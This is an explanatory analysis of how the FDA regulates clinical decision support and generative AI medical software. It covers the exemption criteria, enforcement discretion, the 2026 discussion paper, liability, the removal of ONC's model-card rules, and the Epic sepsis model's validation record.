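Updates can also make a maker's validation results out of date. If a company validates its chatbot in March and its supplier changes the underlying model in June, the published results may no longer describe the product doctors are using.

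FDA staff said at the town hall that the agency may ask for information on usability testing if it isn't clear whether software meets Criterion 4. The agency seems likely to ask for this information about chatbots.

### Drafting notes and suggesting diagnoses

Some documentation tools draft the medical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient. A tool that does only this may count as administrative support and not need the decision support exemption. A tool that also adds its own diagnosis is decision support.

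If a doctor says "this looks like bronchitis" and the software writes that down, it is recording the doctor's judgment. But it is making a recommendation if the doctor only asks questions and the software enters "bronchitis" as the assessment. The two notes could be identical, so a careful developer would label any diagnosis that came from the software.

Criterion 3 is the most obvious problem, since a drafted note may contain only one diagnosis. The radiology summary tool in the FDA's examples also suggests a single diagnosis, and the agency chooses not to regulate it. But that tool applies guidelines to a specialist's written findings. After a ten-minute conversation about a cough, several diagnoses may still be reasonable, and a note-drafting tool would be safer if it listed them.

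Criterion 1 could also matter, because the tool processes sound. Transcribing speech seems different from diagnosing bronchitis by the sound of a cough, since the tool records what people say and doesn't measure anything about the body. The guidance doesn't address this, but a tool that treated a patient's hoarse voice as evidence of disease would probably fail Criterion 1.

Software that both writes the note and suggests a diagnosis also raises a less obvious problem under Criterion 4. The doctor may check the diagnosis against the note, but if the patient mentioned chest pain and the software left it out, the two would agree and both would be wrong. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". Linking each statement in the note to the transcript would help, but it wouldn't show the doctor a symptom missing from the note. The doctor would have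 to remember it or read the whole transcript.

### A general-purpose model that a doctor happens to use

The four criteria matter only if a product would otherwise be a device, which depends on its intended use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that makers of general-purpose models say people should not use them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. Health care providers are adopting these models too, according to Penn LDI.

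A doctor pasting a case into a chatbot doesn't show what the chatbot's maker intended. If use alone made software a medical device, a search engine would become one whenever a doctor looked up a dose.

The FDA's regulation on intended use partly supports this. Under the regulation, the FDA doesn't consider a company to intend an unapproved use of its device solely because the company knows that clinicians use the device that way. But that protection applies to devices that the FDA has authorized or exempted from 510(k) review, so it doesn't directly cover a chatbot that has never been through the device process. The FDA could also point to other evidence of intent, such as advertisements aimed at hospitals, a login for doctors or a feature that imports patient records.

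In the 2024 version of their study, Weissman and colleagues described the models' advice as "in violation of FDA's requirements". In the 2025 abstract, they dropped that phrase and suggested a need for regulation "if LLMs are formally deployed for clinical use". The later wording is closer to the law, because what a model writes doesn't make it a device unless its maker intends a medical use.

If a general-purpose model did count as having a medical purpose, it would have more trouble meeting the criteria than either of the specialized tools. It serves the public as well as clinicians, so Criterion 3 would be hard to meet. Many such models also accept photographs of rashes and scans and answer urgent questions.

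This gives the model's maker an incentive to add a disclaimer rather than a feature that shows doctors the relevant guideline passages. The feature would make the model safer for the people who already use it for medicine, but advertising it would be evidence of a medical purpose. A disclaimer is cheaper and legally safer, even if it doesn't change how doctors use the product.

However, if a hospital supplier connects the same model to patient records and instructs it to suggest treatments, the supplier has given the combined product a medical purpose. The supplier would then have to show that the product meets the criteria or go through the device process.

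### Software for patients and caregivers

Criterion 3 covers only recommendations to a health care professional, so software that advises patients or caregivers can't qualify for the exemption, even if it uses only published guidelines and explains every step. The FDA says such software meets the definition of a device.

The limit probably exists because the exemption depends on the user being able to catch mistakes. A pharmacist who reads that a drug is unsafe with kidney disease can check the patient's latest results and interpret them, but many patients can't. However, the rule overlooks differences among patients and among warnings. Some patients with rare diseases know more about their condition than their family doctors do, and a patient can understand a warning about a recorded penicillin allergy as easily as a nurse can.

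The software's intended user matters more than who eventually reads the information. One program the FDA treats as exempt gathers care instructions and medication needs after an operation to help a clinician prepare discharge papers. A clinician reviews the papers before the patient reads them. At the town hall, FDA staff discussed software in an ultrasound device that patients use on themselves. They said the software would fail Criterion 3 if it gave its recommendations to the patient, even with a doctor supervising the treatment.

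The policy on single recommendations doesn't cover patient products either, because it applies to tools for clinicians. The FDA refers makers of patient products to its other digital health policies, including its general wellness policy and one on products that store, transfer or display data from medical devices. The policy on mobile medical applications is the closest match for patient decision support. In the 2022 version, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against apps that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a clinician. It took the same approach to apps that help patients manage a disease without suggesting specific treatments.

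A hay fever app that listed possible causes of a runny nose and told the user when to see a doctor would resemble the FDA's symptom checklist. But if it recommended a particular antihistamine, it would be suggesting a specific treatment, which neither of the two mobile app examples covers.

A chatbot can cross that line within one conversation, for example by listing possible causes of a headache and then, when the user asks, recommending a drug and a dose. The FDA wrote the symptom checklist example for a much more limited kind of app.

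Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is already an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care, and they want the FDA to step in. Their argument is stronger than it would be for an ordinary chatbot, since having "Health" in the product's name encourages people to ask medical questions. It still depends on whether the product's design and marketing outweigh the company's stated purpose. Even if they do, the FDA could decide that some of the product's functions are close enough to a symptom checklist to leave alone.

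Penn LDI suggests that the models' tendency to give emergency advice could help people who aren't clinicians. A program that gave a bystander instructions for treating an overdose might well save lives. But it would fail Criterion 3 and Criterion 4, so its maker would need authorization or a new enforcement policy from the FDA.

The FDA says in the January guidance that it supports greater access to decision support for patients and will add examples to its existing policies "as appropriate", but it doesn't give a date. The guidance leaves out the labeling rules for decision support software that drug companies distribute. A separate final guidance from October 2026 covers drug companies' apps.

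### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many in the industry had expected draft guidance instead. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper has no legal force and changes no policy.

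The FDA proposes to judge the risk of a device by what it does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity:

1. giving information without directing the user
2. directing the user toward an action
3. taking action under a clinician's supervision
4. acting with full autonomy

Unlike the four criteria, this approach accounts for the severity of harm, so two tools that work the same way could face different evidence requirements. Tools for patients might also face tighter controls because patients are less able to recognize errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

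The paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions are devices. Covington notes that the FDA acknowledges the wide use of generative AI in health care but says that "some or all" of those uses may fall outside the focus of its device oversight. This question matters most at the lowest level of activity. When the user is a clinician, software that gives information without directing a decision seems very similar to exempt decision support, so much of that level may be outside the FDA's authority. The same function could be a device if the user is a patient.

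In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating devices by activity and harm, but asks the FDA not to use the word "device" for software that doesn't meet the legal definition.

### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to reviewing these devices before sale, which draws on how doctors qualify. Ordinary device tests work best when a product accepts a limited range of inputs and gives predictable outputs. But nobody can test a chatbot on every question a doctor might ask, just as no medical school can test a student on every possible patient.

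A device would first go through benchmarking, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* compares to board exams. The maker would run it on standard sets of test cases to measure its medical knowledge, its safety and how well it handles unfamiliar cases. It would then go through clinical confirmation, which resembles a young doctor's supervised practice. The options, from less to more demanding according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, are:

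- testing the device on records of past patients
- running it alongside real care without letting it affect treatment (shadow deployment)
- having it deal with standardized patients, such as actors who follow a script
- asking clinicians to judge its answers
- following patients in a prospective study

The company selling the finished product would have to show that it works, even if another company built the underlying model. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and device makers could refer to that file with permission. This might help a small company get through device review. It would do little for a company seeking the decision support exemption, because Criterion 4 concerns what the clinician, rather than the FDA, can review.

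The FDA also has to choose what to compare a device with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possibilities from the paper: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice". These could give opposite results. If the panel's consensus is right in 95 of 100 cases and the median clinician in 80, a device that is right in 85 does better than the clinician but worse than the panel.

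The lower standard is easier to defend for patients who would otherwise see an average doctor or none. It makes less sense for a device that advises specialists, who may already do better than 85. Neither comparison measures how well a doctor and a device perform together, which is what matters when the doctor makes the final decision.

### Legal doubts

The FDA says the paper isn't meant to address whether the agency already has the legal authority for these approaches. Lenz thinks the testing before sale would fit within existing processes, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do.

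The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterward, for example by repeating the benchmarks or having clinicians review a sample of the device's answers. Lenz thinks these ideas for monitoring devices after sale may require new legal authority. The agency has suggested similar trade-offs before, but Lenz has found it reluctant to make them in practice.

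Comparing devices with doctors raises another difficulty, because states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and worry about confusion between regulators. The term "competency" shouldn't be a problem by itself, since testing a device like a doctor doesn't make it one. A device that diagnosed patients and prescribed drugs without a clinician would raise a harder question, because the FDA might authorize it while a state medical board concluded that it was practicing medicine without a license.

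Under current law, a product can get 510(k) clearance only if it is substantially equivalent to an existing device. Performing as well as a median clinician doesn't prove that, so some of the first generative AI devices may have to use the De Novo route.

The comment period closed on October 19. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA's key guidance documents on AI devices came years after its 2019 discussion paper. In the meantime, the agency may set policy through decisions on individual products. It did so with plans that let makers update an AI device without a new review each time, accepting the first in 2020, several years before Congress authorized such plans.

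## What it means when the FDA chooses not to enforce

A company that sells a single-answer tool under the January 2026 policy is selling an unreviewed medical device. The FDA has said it doesn't intend to enforce any device requirements against such a tool, including those that apply after sale.

| | Exempt tool | Tool under enforcement discretion | Regulated device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally a device? | No | Yes | Yes |
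| FDA review before sale | None | None | Usually, though most class I devices are exempt |
| Reporting injuries and malfunctions | No duty under device law | A duty in law that the FDA doesn't plan to enforce | Required |
| How the FDA can change its mind | New guidance on the criteria, or an order after a finding of likely serious harm and at least 30 days of comment | New guidance, with no finding of harm | Formal procedures, or a new enforcement policy |
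| Protection from injury lawsuits | None from device law | None from device law, and the lack of authorization may help the patient | Strong after premarket approval, weak after 510(k) clearance |

The FDA could have waived fewer requirements. According to the FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), even makers of low-risk devices exempt from premarket review must register, follow good manufacturing practices and report harm. The FDA expects the maker of an ordinary stethoscope to report a serious injury, but not the maker of a program that picks antibiotics.

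NIH describes enforcement discretion a little more narrowly. It lists premarket submissions, registration and listing, and quality system requirements as examples of what the FDA usually waives, but doesn't mention injury reports. NIH advises companies to keep a quality system anyway, and warns that they may still have to satisfy other authorities, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the office that enforces medical privacy rules.

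### Why outsiders can rarely force the FDA to act

The main obstacle for anyone who objects to the policy is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the FDA. Prisoners sentenced to death in Oklahoma and Texas asked the agency to stop the states from using drugs for lethal injection, because it had never approved them for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

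The Court gave several reasons. An agency has to decide whether a violation is worth its limited staff and money, and it knows more about that than a judge does. An agency that does nothing usually isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property, and a court has something definite to review when the agency does act. The Court also compared a decision not to enforce to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

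Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose, but he thought the presumption was "fundamentally at odds with rule-of-law principles". He would have let courts review an agency's refusal to enforce and defer to the agency when it had a sensible reason.

The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* stresses that a challenger can overcome the presumption if the statute gives the agency guidelines for enforcement. The Court found none in the FDA's statute, whose enforcement provisions mostly set out what the agency may do. Different wording can change the result. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the FDA to block imports of another lethal injection drug, because under the import provision the government "shall" refuse such drugs.

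In a footnote, the Court left open whether judges could review a general policy "so extreme as to amount to an abdication" of an agency's responsibilities. That question is more relevant to decision support software, because the FDA has announced a policy for a whole group of products instead of declining to pursue one company. Lower courts have been more willing to review general policies than single refusals. In 2019 a federal judge in Maryland reviewed one such policy, the FDA's guidance on e-cigarettes, and struck it down.

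The decision support policy would be harder to attack as an abdication, because it covers a small share of devices and leaves the rest of the FDA's oversight in place. Section 520(o) also expressly preserves the agency's enforcement discretion. The complaint that the FDA skipped public comment is more promising because it concerns how the agency made the policy, not whether it must take enforcement action.

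Anyone challenging the policy in court would still have to show that it had harmed them. A patient could hardly show this before being injured, and afterward would have more to gain by suing the software company. A competitor would be better placed to show harm. Arnold & Porter expect companies with FDA-cleared products to watch for wellness products that make similar claims without review. The maker of a cleared heart risk calculator might likewise argue that it was losing sales to a rival that had avoided the expense of FDA review.

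### How easily the FDA could withdraw the policy

The FDA can end the policy on single recommendations just by revising its guidance. It doesn't have to find harm or hold a comment period, as it must to issue an order against an exempt tool.

Companies have some protection. Under the FDA's rules, its employees may depart from a guidance document only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement, so an inspector can't decide alone to ignore the policy.

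An attempt to withdraw leniency from a whole industry can also fail. For decades, the FDA mostly left alone the tests that laboratories develop and run themselves. In 2024 it issued a rule stating that these tests were devices, and it planned to phase out its leniency over four years. NIH used this plan as its example of how enforcement discretion can end. But laboratories sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, holding that the tests were not devices.

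Makers of single-answer software could try the same defense. If the FDA ended the policy and acted against one of them, the company could argue that its product had always given "recommendations" and had never been a device. The court would decide that question for itself. The FDA could therefore withdraw the policy easily, but enforcing the change would risk a ruling that rejects the legal interpretation behind the policy.

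A company can challenge the FDA's interpretation in court once the agency acts against it, but a patient who thinks the FDA should have acted usually can't challenge the agency's inaction there.

### Why not just reinterpret the law?

The FDA could have announced that a single answer counts as a recommendation, which would have made many of these tools exempt. It hasn't explained why it didn't. Gonzalez and Newberger say the outcome is the same for developers either way, but point out that the FDA can still withdraw its leniency.

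The FDA probably chose this policy largely for its flexibility. The policy also lets the agency require that only one option be clinically appropriate, a condition that isn't in the Act. If the agency had conceded that a single answer can be a recommendation, it would have had trouble limiting that concession to cases with only one good option, because a program that named one of three suitable drugs would have had the same claim to the exemption.

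Changing its interpretation would also have been awkward for the FDA, because it would have meant admitting that the earlier one was wrong. The agency had defended that interpretation against the CDS Coalition's petition only a year before, and companies that had gone through device review because of it might have questioned whether the review had been necessary.

Enforcement discretion suits the FDA better than it suits companies. A developer has to invest for years in a product whose legal position depends on guidance the agency can change. Large companies can bear that risk more easily than a start-up whose investors want to know whether it is selling an unauthorized device.

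### If a patient is hurt

Patients can't sue to enforce the FDA's statute. They have to sue under state law, usually by claiming that the software was defective, its maker was careless or the doctor committed malpractice. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that liability for malfunctions and misread results remains an issue whether or not a product needs FDA review.

Premarket approval protects device makers from many of these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks state claims that would impose different safety requirements on a device with this approval. But the Court had held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance gives little such protection, because the FDA checks mainly whether the device is equivalent to an older one. *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), a law review article, reports that AI devices reach the market "overwhelmingly"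 through 510(k). Most makers of AI software would therefore gain little immunity from FDA review, though they could cite the clearance as evidence that they had been careful.

An exempt tool has no such clearance to cite, but its maker has at least broken no device rules. A company relying on enforcement discretion is more exposed. In some states, violating a safety law can count as evidence of negligence or even establish it, so a patient's lawyer might tell the jury that the company sold a device without the required authorization. The company would reply that the FDA had publicly said it didn't intend to enforce that requirement. The FDA's statement binds neither the patient nor the state court, so the company can't be sure this reply would work.

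Doctors remain responsible for their own decisions. If a program recommends an antibiotic and shows that it found no allergies, but the patient had mentioned one that morning, the doctor would struggle to blame the software. The more clearly a tool shows the basis for its recommendations under Criterion 4, the easier it is to argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake, which may shift some liability away from the software's maker.

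Lawsuits are a poor check on risk scores in particular, because a score can be wrong for thousands of people without giving any one of them a good case. If a program puts a patient's one-year risk at 5% instead of 10%, the patient may never learn that a program was involved, and would have trouble proving that the right number would have changed the treatment. A patient given the wrong drug can more easily identify the error.

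### The certification rules that are about to lapse

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a separate federal office, has required some software makers to disclose how their models work. ONC runs a voluntary certification program for electronic health record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, so developers have a strong reason to join.

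ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) added requirements for "decision support interventions" to that program. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that, since January 2025, developers have had to manage the risks of predictive tools such as sepsis alerts and give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it.

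These disclosures, often called AI model cards, overlap heavily with what the FDA recommends under Criterion 4. Certified developers had to provide them, whereas the FDA's list is optional and nobody checks an exempt tool against it before sale. But according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the certification rule covered predictive tools supplied as part of certified software, so a start-up selling a separate program could fall outside it. The rule also required developers to report how well a tool performed, but didn't require the tool to perform well.

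On October 26, 2026, ONC finalized HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that ended the source attribute and risk management requirements. The December 2025 proposal would have cut 34 of the program's 60 criteria. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC scaled this back significantly, and the final rule cuts 14. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the final rule still removes the model cards.

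ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets a main effective date of December 27, 60 days after publication, and a few provisions take effect on January 1, 2027. In early December the old requirements are still formally in force, but developers have little reason to improve their disclosures.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives ONC's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory approach to AI. The first may well be true, since a busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 facts about a model. But the requirements had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop them, which left little time to demonstrate clinical utility. The most likely readers were also the hospital staff who decide which models to buy and test, rather than doctors at the bedside.

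Congress treated certification as a partial substitute for FDA oversight of electronic patient records. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j* exempts these records from the device definition only if they are part of certified health IT, but it sets no such condition for decision support.

### What hospitals check for themselves

With fewer federal checks, more depends on the hospitals that buy these tools. In a 2023 survey of about 2,400 US hospitals, analyzed in a January 2025 *Health Affairs* study, some 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these tests.

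ONC published newer survey results in September 2025. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% said they monitored it after they started using it.

In 2023, about 25% of hospitals were using predictive models without having tested the models' accuracy locally. If the two surveys are comparable, the share fell to about 13% a year later. The drop is encouraging, but hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital that runs one quick test can give the same answer as one with a team of statisticians.

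Some tools are also nearly impossible to test at a single hospital. One of the FDA's examples estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant. Suppose a hospital does 30 transplants a year and the program predicts an average risk of 10%, or three deaths. If five patients died, the hospital couldn't tell whether the program was wrong or the patients were unlucky. Finding out would take data from many hospitals, which nobody is required to collect.

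### What happened with sepsis alerts

An unreviewed model can spread widely before anyone outside the company that made it tests it properly. For example, Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, offered its customers a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals used it without FDA review.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using data from about 38,500 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It produced alerts for 6,971 stays, and about 12% of those involved sepsis, so a doctor would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

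The researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients, using the area under the curve. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Epic objected that the study didn't reflect the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model.

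In a later study of the same early version, a Michigan team looked at when the model made its predictions. It did well, at 0.87, when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

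A weak model can still be useful if a hospital organizes its work around it. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients either to standard care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic model's alerts. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours with standard care. They also spent slightly more days alive and out of the hospital over the next four weeks. This was one hospital with pharmacists ready to respond, so others might not get the same benefit.

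In 2022, Epic released a revised model that used different data and a different definition of sepsis, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. This addresses some of the criticism but makes every hospital's version slightly different. Good results at one hospital would be weaker evidence that the model works at another, so local testing matters even more.

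The FDA first authorized an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in April 2024, when it granted De Novo classification to Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. In May 2026, it cleared Bayesian Health's tool for continuous monitoring. By then, hospitals had been relying for years on sepsis alerts that the FDA had not reviewed.

### Devices that the FDA leaves alone without saying so

Sepsis alerts don't fit any of the three columns in the table above. The FDA regards them as devices, and the new policy doesn't cover them, so the makers of unauthorized alerts have neither an exemption nor a promise of leniency. Still, there appear to be no public warning letters about hospital sepsis alerts.

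The FDA does sometimes act against unauthorized health software, usually starting with a warning letter, a public notice that accuses a company of breaking the law and asks for a correction. In February 2025 it sent one to Exer Labs over a program that used AI to assess patients' movements. WHOOP publicly disputed the warning letter it received that July, and the FDA reversed its position within six months. A company that receives such a letter might reasonably decide to wait for the policy to change.

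Gonzalez and Newberger describe how unevenly non-enforcement has worked for wearables. Large technology companies sold heart rate features for years on a legal basis that was "always a little hazy". When smaller, more cautious companies asked the FDA about similar products, it told them the products were devices. A written policy is better because companies are no longer at a disadvantage for asking permission.

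### Unvalidated scores and delayed tools

Gonzalez and Newberger worry that the FDA may have put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent. The history of Epic's model supports their concern about unvalidated risk scores. Epic's own figures overstated the model's performance for at least one large hospital, and the problem became widely known only after outside researchers had access to thousands of records. The same could happen with a heart risk calculator sold under the new policy. Each error would probably do less harm, since the doctor has time to think, but the errors would also be harder to see.

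FDA review might not have caught the problem. A reviewer would presumably have asked for results from hospitals that hadn't helped develop the model. But *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* questions how the agency can find so many AI devices "substantially equivalent" to existing products. An equivalence review also isn't designed to predict how a model will perform at each hospital that buys it, and a single review before sale can't show whether the model will get worse as patients and record-keeping change.

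Waiting for FDA review can also harm patients. Bayesian Health's product grew out of a Johns Hopkins University system that researchers studied in five hospitals. They reported in 2022 that the death rate among patients with sepsis was about 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when a clinician responded to the system's alert within three hours. The study wasn't randomized, and clinicians may have responded faster for other reasons that also helped the patients. But even half that effect would mean about 16 fewer deaths per 1,000 such patients. The FDA cleared the product almost four years after the study. The company surely spent some of that time on its own preparation, but hospitals that waited for clearance went without the tool.

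The case for leniency is stronger for the tools that the policy covers. A program that applies a published guideline to choose an antibiotic is easy for a doctor to check, and months of review would add little. The case is weaker for a statistical risk score, which a doctor can't check by looking at one patient and which a small hospital may not be able to test.

The FDA could treat the two differently without bringing back premarket review. It could ask makers of risk scores to publish results from hospitals that took no part in developing them. It could also enforce the duties to register and to report serious harm, as it does for exempt class I devices. The FDA has waived registration along with everything else, so it has no list of the tools companies are selling under its policy and would have trouble finding the users of a tool that turned out to be dangerous.
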